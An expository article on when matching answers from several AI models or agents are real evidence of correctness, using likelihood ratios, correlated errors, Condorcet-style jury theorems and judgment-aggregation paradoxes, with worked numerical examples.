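# When agreement among AI agents is evidence and when it is an artifact

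## What makes agreement count as evidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not their answers are right. People who cannot check an answer often ask the same model again, or ask one or more other models. If the replies match, the answer seems more likely to be right. Companies have built products on this habit. Microsoft's Researcher tool has a mode called Model Council, which runs one question through a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic. It then summarizes where the two reports agree and differ, so that the user can choose "with higher confidence". The search company Perplexity has a product of the same name that sends each query to three models. According to Thomson Reuters, the Perplexity product's selling point is that it treats disagreement between the models as a signal, so agreement counts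 as a mark of confidence.

Matching answers can deserve a great deal of trust or almost none, depending on why they match. Probability theory makes this precise. An *agent* is one source of an answer, either a language model or one run of a model with its own prompt, role or tools. A *panel* is a set of agents that answer the same question separately before someone combines their answers. An agent's *competence* is the probability that it answers a given kind of question correctly.

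### How people collect several answers

The simplest method uses a single model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed *self-consistency*, which samples many chains of reasoning from one model and keeps the most frequent final answer. The method rests on the hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while faulty ones are less likely to agree.

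A panel of different models uses replies from several systems instead of repeated samples from one, in the hope that systems built by different companies will make different mistakes.

Some models assess answers written by other models instead of answering the question themselves. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this practice for rating chatbots. Under the formal definition in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge's output can be a score, a label, a ranking, a preference between two replies or a written rationale. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) replaced the single judge with a panel of different models. This raises the question of agreement again, now among the judges, because several of them may approve the same bad answer.

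Finally, in *debate*, agents see one another's answers and may revise their own before a vote. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer separately. They then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own, repeating this over several rounds.

### The likelihood ratio

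Agreement supports an answer to the extent that it would be more probable if the answer were right than if it were wrong. The *likelihood ratio* is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. Forensic scientists use the same quantity for fingerprints and DNA, and Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) argue that it is the best measure of the value of a piece of evidence. It works on odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

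$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement, if the answer is right})}{P(\text{agreement, if the answer is wrong})}$$

People tend to forget the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the agents would agree on an answer if it were wrong. Three agents that say yes to every question will always agree, and they will all be right whenever the answer is yes. Their agreement still has a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would also have said yes if the answer were no.

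Calculating a panel's reliability from that of its individual agents requires knowing how their answers depend on one another. The convenient assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth is fixed, one agent's answer provides no further information about another's. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* states the assumption for two witnesses: given that a claim is true, or given that it is false, the first witness's assertion of it does not change the probability that the second will assert it too.

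The words "once the truth is fixed" matter because competent agents are all tracking the same fact and so should agree more often than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, illustrate this with a court. One competent juror's opinion that the defendant is guilty makes guilt more likely, which makes the next juror more likely to think so too. Such dependence is harmful only if it remains once the truth is fixed. The classical form of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result behind most faith in majority votes, assumes that no such dependence remains.

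### Three agents and a yes-or-no question

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each agent is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and all three say yes.

If the agents are conditionally independent and yes is right, this vote has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. If no is right, all three must have erred, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The likelihood ratio is 0.343/0.027, or about 12.7, and since the odds began at even, the answer is right with probability 0.927. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula. A unanimous panel of K independent agents, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, is correct with probability

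$$\frac{1}{1 + (q/p)^K}$$

If the three agents are instead copies that always give the same reply, a unanimous yes has probability 0.7 when yes is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio drops to 2.3, and the probability that yes is right drops to 0.70. A single agent's yes would give the same figures, so the second and third replies add no evidence.

A user who sees one unanimous vote cannot tell which of these panels produced it. Over many questions, however, the independent panel is unanimous only 37% of the time (0.343 + 0.027), while the copies are always unanimous. Constant unanimity among moderately accurate agents is therefore a reason to suspect that they are not independent, but it is not proof, because easy questions also produce unanimity.

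The result also depends on the starting odds. If yes had been only 10% likely at the outset, the same three independent votes would have raised it to about 59% instead of 93%.

Most real panels presumably fall somewhere between independence and copying, and the usual measure of where they fall is the *error correlation*. Each agent scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one over a set of questions, and the error correlation is the correlation between two agents' scores. It is 0 for agents that err independently and 1 for copies. If our three agents act as copies on a random fifth of questions and answer independently on the rest, every pair has an error correlation of 0.2. All three are then right on 41% of questions and all three wrong on 8%, so a unanimous answer is right 84% of the time. This panel agrees on half of all questions, more often than the independent panel did, but each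 agreement is weaker evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is one of several attempts to measure this correlation in real models.

### Where the wrong answers go

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so agents that get it wrong always agree with each other. With more options, mistaken agents may give different answers, so agreement can be strong evidence even when the agents are quite unreliable. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, a philosophy paper on testimony, gives an example in which several witnesses, who may well be liars, each name the same suspect out of ten without colluding. Liars would name the same suspect only by luck, so if enough witnesses agree, they are very probably telling the truth.

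Suppose a question has ten options, all equally likely beforehand, and three agents each have a 40% chance of answering correctly and err independently. If wrong answers are spread evenly, an agent picks any given wrong option with probability 0.6/9, or about 0.067. All three choose the right answer with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and all three choose the same wrong answer with probability 9 × 0.067³, or about 0.0027. When all three agree, they are therefore right 0.064/(0.064 + 0.0027) of the time, or 96%.

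Now suppose that the question contains a decoy, one tempting wrong option that every mistaken agent picks. The agents are no less competent than before, and all three are still right with probability 0.064. But all three now choose the decoy with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and agreement is right only 0.064/(0.064 + 0.216) of the time, about 23%. That is worse than the 40% that a single agent would have earned: hearing the second and third agents concur should *lower* one's confidence. The cases in between, with the remaining errors spread evenly over the other eight options, look like this:

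| Share of mistaken agents that pick the decoy | Chance that three agreeing agents are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 9 (errors scatter evenly) | 96% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% |
| 2 in 3 | 50% |
| All | 23% |

How wrong answers are distributed therefore matters as much as competence. If all wrong agents chose the same wrong answer, each of the three agents would need to be right about 74% of the time for their agreement to be as reliable as it is at 40% when errors scatter.

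The error correlation is zero in every row of that table. Whether one agent is wrong is unrelated to whether another is, and only the content of their mistakes changes from row to row. The answers stop being conditionally independent because one agent's wrong answer helps predict what another's wrong answer will be. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures shared failures and matching wrong answers separately. *Joint failure* is the probability that both of two models are wrong, given that at least one is. Of the questions both models get wrong, *error agreement* is the share on which they give the same wrong answer. In the example, joint failure is 43% in every row, while error agreement rises from 11% in the top row to 100% in the bottom row.

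Decoys are fairly common outside arithmetic puzzles. Someone who does not know that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg will usually guess Philadelphia rather than pick one of the state's towns at random.

### Agreement without truth

Agents can come to agree for reasons unconnected with whether they are right, and the reasons fall under three heads.

The agents' answers may share a *common cause* other than the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who are more lenient when the sun shines. Even if the jurors never speak to each other, and even among equally innocent defendants, one vote to acquit makes another more likely. For language models, the common cause is mostly training. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) points to overlapping training text and similar training objectives as sources of shared blind spots. The cause can also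 be specific to the question. If three agents read the same mistaken web page before answering, their matching answers provide no more evidence than that page does. A user who knew every common cause could account for them all and then treat the answers as independent, but users seldom know even what text a model was trained on.

Agents may also *influence* one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that if most members of a group follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. If the three agents of 70% competence from the earlier example see each other's answers, and a lone dissenter always gives way, the final vote is unanimous on every question but right on only 78% of them, as often as the first-round majority was. A user who saw only the final vote and assumed the agents were independent would estimate a 93% chance that the answer was right. Influence can also help,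 since an agent may change its answer because another has shown it a real mistake, which is the hope behind debate. But a user can't tell from the final vote whether agents changed their answers because of an argument or because they were outnumbered.

The third route is *selection or training for agreement*. Any five answers to a yes-or-no question include at least three that match, so somebody who asks five agents and reports only three from the larger side can always show a unanimous panel. At 70% competence, that panel is right 84% of the time. Somebody who keeps asking until three replies say yes will eventually get them whatever the truth is, and so learns almost nothing from them. Training can also make a model more likely to agree. Developers commonly adjust a model according to people's ratings of its replies, and if raters prefer replies that agree with what has already been said,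 the model will tend to agree. Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were rather "agreeable" and suggested this kind of training as a possible reason.

### Checking from outside

An outside check tests the answer itself instead of comparing agents' replies. A programmer can run the code and see whether it produces the right output. A mathematician can pass a proof to a proof checker, a program that tests every step against formal rules. The result does not depend on how many agents thought the code or proof was correct, or on what they had read.

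Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and one wrong program in twenty. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 20. For the agents who were right only 23% of the time because of the decoy, passing raises that figure to about 86%, provided the tests catch this particular mistake at least as often as others. A check also changes how extra agents help. A lone correct agent loses a vote, but with a reliable checker one correct answer is enough. Among three independent agents who are each right 40% of the time, at least one is right on 78% of questions (1 − 0.6³). Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that more samples provide more candidates to filter where a checker exists, but may only repeat a shared misconception where none does. Even a reliable checker can't produce a correct answer if every candidate contains the same error.

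In practice, it can be hard to separate agreement from a real check. A model that judges another model's answer by reading it is one more agent with its own training and blind spots, so its approval is another instance of agreement. A judge that runs the code is closer to a real check. If a model misreads a task, the tests it writes for its own program may repeat the mistake. A proof checker establishes that a proof follows from its formal premises, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what everyone took it to mean.

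## Jury theorems for voters who make the same mistakes

When nobody can run the code or check the proof, a user can judge an answer only by the agents' votes. Theorists have studied how reliable majority votes are since 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about them. Most later writers were thinking of jurors and citizens, but the mathematics applies unchanged to a panel of AI agents.

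### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's setting is a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number of voters, N, each choose an answer, and the majority decides. Suppose every voter has the same competence p, and write q = 1 − p for the chance of an error. If the voters err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k q^{N-k}$$

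Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum runs over every k that makes a majority. The theorem is that if p is above one half, this probability rises as voters join and approaches 1. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the probability is 0.784 for three voters, 0.837 for five and 0.901 for nine. Large groups can be very reliable even when each voter is barely better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that 100,000 voters with a competence of only 0.51 would produce a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. The probability approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles ever closer to p, which is above one half.

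By the same law, adding voters who are usually wrong makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time. Adding voters who are usually right can also reduce accuracy if they are less competent than the existing ones. If an agent who is right 90% of the time votes with two agents who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the strongest agent would do better alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better, because each new member may be less competent than the existing ones.

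P_N is an average over all the votes a panel might cast, but a user has one particular vote in hand. If *a* voters favor one answer and *b* the other, that pattern has a probability proportional to pᵃqᵇ if the majority is right and to qᵃpᵇ if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore (p/q) raised to the power a − b. With a margin of d = a − b votes and even starting odds, the majority is right with probability

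$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^d}$$

This is the earlier formula for a unanimous panel, with the margin in place of the panel's size. At a competence of 0.7, a 6–3 majority among nine agents is therefore as likely to be correct as a 3–0 majority among three (0.927), because the three opposing votes cancel three of the six. A 9–0 vote would give 0.9995. Narrow majorities are much less reliable than the panel's average accuracy suggests. Sasahara and colleagues point out that fourteen such advisers have a correct majority 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they divide 8–6.

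### The effective number of votes

All of these figures assume independence. To see what error correlation does to them, let each voter score 1 when right and 0 when wrong. A single score has variance pq, and two voters with error correlation r have covariance rpq. The share of correct votes is the average of N scores, so its variance adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides by N²:

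$$\text{Var(share)} = \frac{Npq + N(N-1)\,r\,pq}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr)}{N}$$

For n independent voters the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes whose share would vary as much as the correlated panel's:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

As N grows, this number does not grow with it. It approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

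| Error correlation | 3 agents | 9 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, nine agents provide about as much evidence as three and a half independent agents, and another ninety-one add only slightly more than one independent agent would.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) provides an extreme case from the stock market, using daily Buy and Sell calls on large US-listed stocks from Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. When all three rated the same stock, they unanimously chose Buy more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, no better than the average model, whereas a majority of three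 independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The correlation is less informative about the models than it looks, because models that choose Buy for nearly every stock are bound to be right and wrong together. The calculation also covers only 177 calls in one market over nine months. Panels of AI judges also lose effective votes, but less severely, and one audit estimated that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

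### Hard questions and other common causes

Errors can be strongly correlated even among agents with no training or sources in common, simply because some questions are harder than others. Let t be a question's failure rate, the probability that an agent built to answer such questions gets this one wrong. Suppose that two companies build their agents entirely separately, so that on any given question the agents fail independently. Both then fail on that question with probability t². Averaged over all questions, the probability that both fail is

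$$E[t^2] = E[t]^2 + \text{Var}(t)$$

The term E[t]² is the rate of joint failure we would predict from the agents' average failure rates alone. Var(t) is the excess over that prediction, and it is positive unless every question is equally hard. The part of the error correlation that comes from this excess is called *shared difficulty*. If nothing else links the agents, it equals Var(t) divided by E[t](1 − E[t]).

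Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which shared mistakes make larger groups less accurate. A government asks a group of economists yes-or-no questions. Half the questions are easy, and each economist gets them right 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each economist gets them right 49% of the time. Each economist is therefore right 74% of the time on average, which would be enough for Condorcet's theorem if their errors were independent. But two economists are both wrong on 13% of questions, where independence would predict 6.8%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.32. Larger groups do worse because the majority is more likely to be wrong on the difficult questions as the group grows, and is almost certain to be wrong on them if the group is big enough. Over all the questions, a majority of three is right 74% of the time, a majority of 101 about 71%, and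 a majority of 10,001 about 51%.

"Difficulty" here covers much more than how hard a problem is in itself. The economists of 2007, for example, might all have read the same misleading figures on the health of the banks, or all assumed that the prices of certain financial contracts move independently. Following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, Dietrich and Spiekermann treat votes as independent once every such common cause is held fixed. They therefore define a "problem" as the correct answer together with every circumstance that affects more than one voter.

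This move creates a tension between independence and competence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the same two authors. If the theorist holds only the correct answer fixed, the voters may well be competent, but common causes still link their errors. If the theorist also holds all the common causes fixed, the links disappear, but some of the resulting problems will involve misleading evidence, and on those the voters are more often wrong than right. Hardly any real question therefore satisfies both of Condorcet's premises.

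Their replacement theorem makes a weaker assumption about how competence varies across problems: a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4, a competence of 0.9 at least as common as one of 0.1, and so on. The theorem does not cover the economists above, because their competence is often 0.49 and never 0.51. Under this assumption, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but they never become infallible. Their accuracy approaches the share of problems on which voters are better than a coin flip, plus half the share on which they are exactly as good as one. If 80% of problems are easy, meaning voters do better than a coin flip, and 20% are difficult, meaning they do worse, a huge panel is right 80% of the time. Adding more agents of the same kind therefore removes accidental errors but leaves the errors they share. Raising the limit requires better evidence or better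 training, which turns difficult problems into easy ones.

### Opinion leaders

Another tradition models dependence as copying. In the version that Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong published in 1989, each voter adopts the opinion of a non-voting *opinion leader* with probability π and otherwise judges alone. For AI agents, the leader could be a web page that some of them consult.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, derived the correlation between voters' errors in this model. If the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation is π², where π is the probability that a voter copies the leader. The probability is squared because the leader links two votes only when both voters copy. Voters who copy half the time therefore have an error correlation of only 0.25, so a modest correlation can result from frequent copying.

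More generally, the covariance between any two votes is π²p̂(1 − p̂), where π is the probability that a voter follows the leader and p̂ is the leader's competence. It does not depend on the voters' own competence. Measuring correlation can therefore miss a bad influence. If the leader is always wrong, p̂ is zero and so is the covariance. Suppose voters who would be right 70% of the time alone follow such a leader 30% of the time. Each is now right only 49% of the time, so the majority in a large enough group will almost always be wrong, even though the voters' errors are uncorrelated. A shared influence correlates errors only if it misleads voters on some questions and not others, while one that misleads them on every question just lowers their competence.

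When the leader is only as competent as the other voters, the accuracy of a large group depends on whether π is below a threshold. If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by judging alone and judging correctly, which has probability 0.7 × (1 − π) at a competence of 0.7. This exceeds one half when π is below about 0.29, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08. Below that threshold, a large enough group usually outvotes a mistaken leader, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Above it, the majority of a large group is almost always right when the leader is right and wrong when the leader is wrong, so it is right about 70% of the time. Karge derives the same threshold from a more general theorem that also covers questions with more than two options.

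Other theorists put a condition on the correlation itself, without saying where it comes from. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about large groups still holds if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved a broader result: a suitably chosen voting rule converges on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. The variance formula above shows why this should work, since the variance of the vote share then shrinks to zero. A nation of voters might meet this condition if most citizens share influences with only a few others, but a panel of language models seems less likely to, because its members have learned from much the same text.

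### What pairwise correlation leaves out

The error correlation describes pairs of agents. The accuracy of a three-agent majority vote also depends on how often all three err together, which pairwise correlations do not determine.

The smallest example has three voters. A 1 marks a wrong vote and a 0 marks a right one, and each panel below produces its four patterns equally often.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
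|---|---|---|
| Error patterns | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 111, 100, 010, 001 |
| Each voter's error rate | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise error correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Majority is right | 25% | 75% |
| A unanimous vote is right | always | never |

In both panels, any two voters are wrong together a quarter of the time, just as two independent coin-flippers would be. Someone who measured every error rate and pairwise correlation would conclude that the panels were identical and that each had three effective votes. Yet Panel B's majority is right three times as often as Panel A's. The last row shows a more serious problem for treating agreement as evidence. Both panels are unanimous on a quarter of questions, but the unanimous answer is always right in Panel A and always wrong in Panel B.

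These panels are contrived, but less artificial ones also come apart. Zhang gives a formula for the majority of three correlated voters, on the assumption that each question has its own competence, drawn from a smooth bell-like or U-shaped curve called a beta distribution:

$$M(r) = \frac{p\,\bigl(p + r(1-p)\bigr)\bigl(3 - 2p + r(2p-1)\bigr)}{1+r}$$

With p = 0.7 and r = 0.2, this gives 74.5%. The panel described earlier whose members act as copies on a random fifth of questions has the same competence and error correlation, but its majority is right 76.7% of the time. The majority of a correlated panel can even be more accurate than that of an independent one. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three advisers in which all three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and all three are wrong on 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and the error correlation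 is 0.52, but the majority is right on 80% of questions, compared with 78.4% for independent advisers. When these correlated advisers are unanimous, however, they are right only 71% of the time, compared with 93% for independent advisers.

The gap can be wider in large panels. Suppose the error correlation is 0.05 and each agent's competence is 0.7. The effective number of votes cannot exceed 20, and 20 independent votes would be right about 97% of the time. If the correlation comes from an equally competent opinion leader, the group is below the tipping point and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If it comes instead from a tenth of questions on which competence drops to 0.4, accuracy levels off at 90%. The effective number of votes is useful for recognizing that a panel of nine may provide less evidence than nine independent votes, but it is a poor guide to how often the panel's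 majority, or its unanimous verdict, will be right.

### When unanimity counts against an answer

A *common-mode failure* is a single cause that makes many agents wrong at once. Even if it is rare, it can account for most of the cases in which all the agents agree.

Suppose that 5% of yes-or-no questions contain a trap that makes every agent wrong, and that on the other 95% the agents answer independently, each with a competence of 0.7. Three agents agree on the right answer with probability 0.95 × 0.343 = 0.326 and on the wrong one with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.027 = 0.076, so a unanimous answer is right 81% of the time. With nine agents, the probability of agreeing on the right answer falls to 0.95 × 0.7⁹ = 0.038, while the probability of agreeing on the wrong one is still about 0.05 because of the trap questions. A unanimous answer is then right only 43% of the time. Its likelihood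 ratio is below 1, so nine matching votes are evidence against the answer.

Nine agents are still a better panel than three. Their majority is right 86% of the time over all questions, compared with 74% for three. The problem is limited to unanimous votes. An 8–1 vote from the same nine agents is right 99.7% of the time, because a single dissent rules out a trap question.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyzed this effect with an imaginary Roman pot. Archaeologists want to know whether it was made in Britain or Italy, and they test the clay for a trace element that indicates Britain. The test gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element on purpose, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive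 results in a row, then falls to 62% after twenty. Because the test errs so often, a contaminated pot is much more likely to produce such a long run than an uncontaminated one. As the run continues, confidence falls toward 50%, not toward zero as in the example above, because contamination gives no information about where the pot was made, whereas the trap in that example always points to the wrong answer.

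Gunn and colleagues then applied the model to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment with eyewitnesses. If one line-up in a hundred steers witnesses toward the suspect, no number of unanimous identifications can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. If one in ten thousand does, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. The Talmud records a rule that fits this pattern. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues find that the rule makes statistical sense on plausible assumptions, though they concede that the judges talked to one another and that the exact curves are unlikely to be correct.

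The paper's final case shows that a very rare failure can still matter. Cryptographers test whether a number is prime with a procedure that catches a non-prime at least three times in four, and they repeat it until the chance of a mistake is supposedly 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error can flip one bit of the program so that it accepts every number. By the paper's estimate, the probability of this is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month of running on a computer without error correction, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk the cryptographers had calculated. Repeating the test on the same damaged program does not reduce this risk.

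The paradox depends on what happens during a failure. If a contaminated pot still tests positive somewhat more often when it is British, confidence dips as the run lengthens and then climbs again toward certainty, because enough results from even a poor test will show where the pot came from. The paradox also depends on how many questions are easy, and the models discussed so far include none that everyone gets right.

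Suppose that 5% of questions are still traps, but all the agents answer another 20% correctly. They answer the remaining 75% independently, each with a 62% chance of being right. Each agent is then right 66.5% of the time overall, as before.

| Agents, all agreeing | Answer is right, no easy questions | Answer is right, 20% easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 75% | 83% |
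| 9 | 43% | 81% |
| Very many | near 0% | 80% |

The easy questions restore most of the value of unanimity without making any agent more competent. In a very large panel, questions of middling difficulty almost never produce a unanimous vote, so nearly all unanimous votes come from questions that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong. The likelihood ratio of unanimity then approaches the share of questions everyone gets right divided by the share everyone gets wrong, here 20/5 = 4, and adding agents cannot raise that limit. A user can trust a unanimous panel on routine questions with few traps, but perhaps not the same panel on questions chosen for their trickiness. Which case applies depends on how often real models all fail together, which researchers have measured.

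### Too little dissent

If perfect agreement can be a bad sign, how much disagreement should a healthy panel show? Sasahara and colleagues answer this for the ideal case of independent and equally competent advisers. They define *visible dissent* as a vote with at least two advisers on each side, since a single dissenter might just be one adviser's slip. For four or more advisers, its probability is

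$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{N-1}(Np+q) - p^{N-1}(Nq+p)$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. A divided panel is not a sign that anything has gone wrong, because even ideal advisers often disagree. Nine ideal advisers with a competence of 0.7 visibly split on 80% of questions. Twenty who are each right 90% of the time still split on 61%, although their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

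As such a panel grows, the chances of a correct majority and of a visible split both approach 1, and competence determines which does so faster. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (4pq)^(N/2), and the chance of a near-unanimous vote roughly like p^N. The two rates are equal when p = 4q, that is, at a competence of 0.8. Below that figure, a large enough panel will be visibly split more often than its majority is right. This first happens with 6 advisers at a competence of 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75. Because a visible split and a correct majority usually occur together, this boundary is little help in deciding whether to believe a given vote. The split rate expected from independent advisers is more useful. A panel that splits much less often than that has what the paper calls a *dissent deficit*, which may mean that its members share errors.

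Sasahara and colleagues simulated the effect with fourteen advisers, each with a 70% chance of being right. Each adviser had a hidden score, made up of a shared part and a private part, and erred when the score crossed a threshold. Independent advisers would visibly split on 95% of questions. That fell to 82.5% when their scores had a correlation of 0.2, and to 63% at 0.5. The chance that all fourteen were wrong rose from one in twenty million for independent advisers to about one in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and one in 66 at 0.5.

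These results come from simulations, and the paper leaves tests on real panels to later work. Positive correlation can sometimes increase dissent. For example, four advisers with an error correlation of 0.37 can split on 40% of questions, when independent ones would split on 26%. Unequal competence can raise or lower the split rate. A mixture of easy and hard questions also closely mimics shared errors. Fourteen independent advisers who face equal numbers of questions on which their competence is 0.51 and 0.89 split on 73% of them rather than 95%, although only the difficulty of the questions connects their answers.

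The nine-agent panels from the table above show how misleading this can be. Independent agents who are right 66.5% of the time would visibly split on 86% of questions and be unanimous on fewer than 3%. The panel with traps but no easy questions splits on 76% and is unanimous on 9%. The panel with easy questions splits on only 68% and is unanimous on 26%. It has the larger dissent deficit, but its unanimous answers are right almost twice as often as those of the panel with traps. A shortfall in dissent is a reason to look for a common cause, but it does not show whether that cause leads the agents toward the truth or away from it. The paper proposes sorting the questions by difficulty before comparing split rates, which usually requires an answer key. It leaves open whether the way the split rate changes as a panel grows could distinguish dependence from mixed difficulty without one.

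## Voting on reasons and voting on conclusions

The jury theorems treat each question on its own, but many answers depend on other answers. A defendant owes damages for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. An AI agent that advises on such a case usually gives its reasons along with its verdict, so several agents can agree or disagree about each of these. When they vote on each reason and on the verdict, the majority answers can contradict each other even though no single agent's answers do.

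### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986 with the example of a three-judge court. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if two *premises* are both true: the contract was valid (P), and the defendant's conduct breached it (Q).

| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
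| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, yet the court accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q", because only Judge 1 belongs to both majorities. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that any group that reasons from premises can become inconsistent in this way, and he named the problem the *discursive dilemma*.

The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises or only on the verdict. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote on P and on Q and derive the verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each judge reaches a verdict alone and the court votes only on the verdict, so the defendant is not liable. Anyone who asks several models a question and counts the final answers is using the conclusion-based procedure.

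Counting conclusions can hide disagreement about the reasons for them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. All three therefore vote against the device, although each premise has majority support.

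Suppose that each premise has a 50% chance of being true and that each employee judges each premise correctly with probability 0.6, independently of everything else. Before anyone votes, the chance that all three premises are true is 12.5%. An observer who sees only the three "no" votes should lower it to 8.9%. An observer who also sees the reasons should instead raise it to 21.6%. The 2–1 majority for each premise makes that premise 60% likely to be true, and 0.6³ is 0.216. The device is still probably a bad buy, but the employees' opinions on the premises are evidence in its favor, even though their votes alone are evidence against it.

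### Why no voting rule escapes

List and Pettit asked whether some cleverer rule than majority voting could avoid the dilemma. The rule would take every member's answers on P, on Q and on "P and Q", and return a set of answers for the group. They proved that no rule can satisfy four conditions, all of which sound modest:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and consistent.
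- *Collective rationality*: the group's answers are complete and consistent too. For each proposition, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
- *Anonymity*: all members count equally, so it makes no difference who holds which opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on that same proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

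Majority voting satisfies all of these except consistency. The theorem also holds if "P or Q" or "if P then Q" replaces "P and Q".

The contract case shows why the conditions clash. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat propositions with the same number of supporters alike. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters among the three judges, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which is also a contradiction.

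The argument extends to any larger odd group. If members are added in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, the three propositions still have equal support. In an even group, a tied vote on P is enough, since P and "not P" then have equal support and the group must accept both or neither.

### What each escape costs

A group that wants consistent answers has to give up one of the four conditions. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews the consequences of giving up each one. Giving up anonymity alone helps little, because the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the opinions of one fixed member. A user who applied such a rule to a panel of models would be consulting one model and ignoring the others.

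A voting rule that gives up universal domain guarantees consistent answers only when opinions fit a certain pattern. Majority voting, for example, gives consistent answers if the members can stand in a line so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents. The majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition, and that member's opinions are consistent. The three judges cannot form such a line, because each of them would have to stand at an end.

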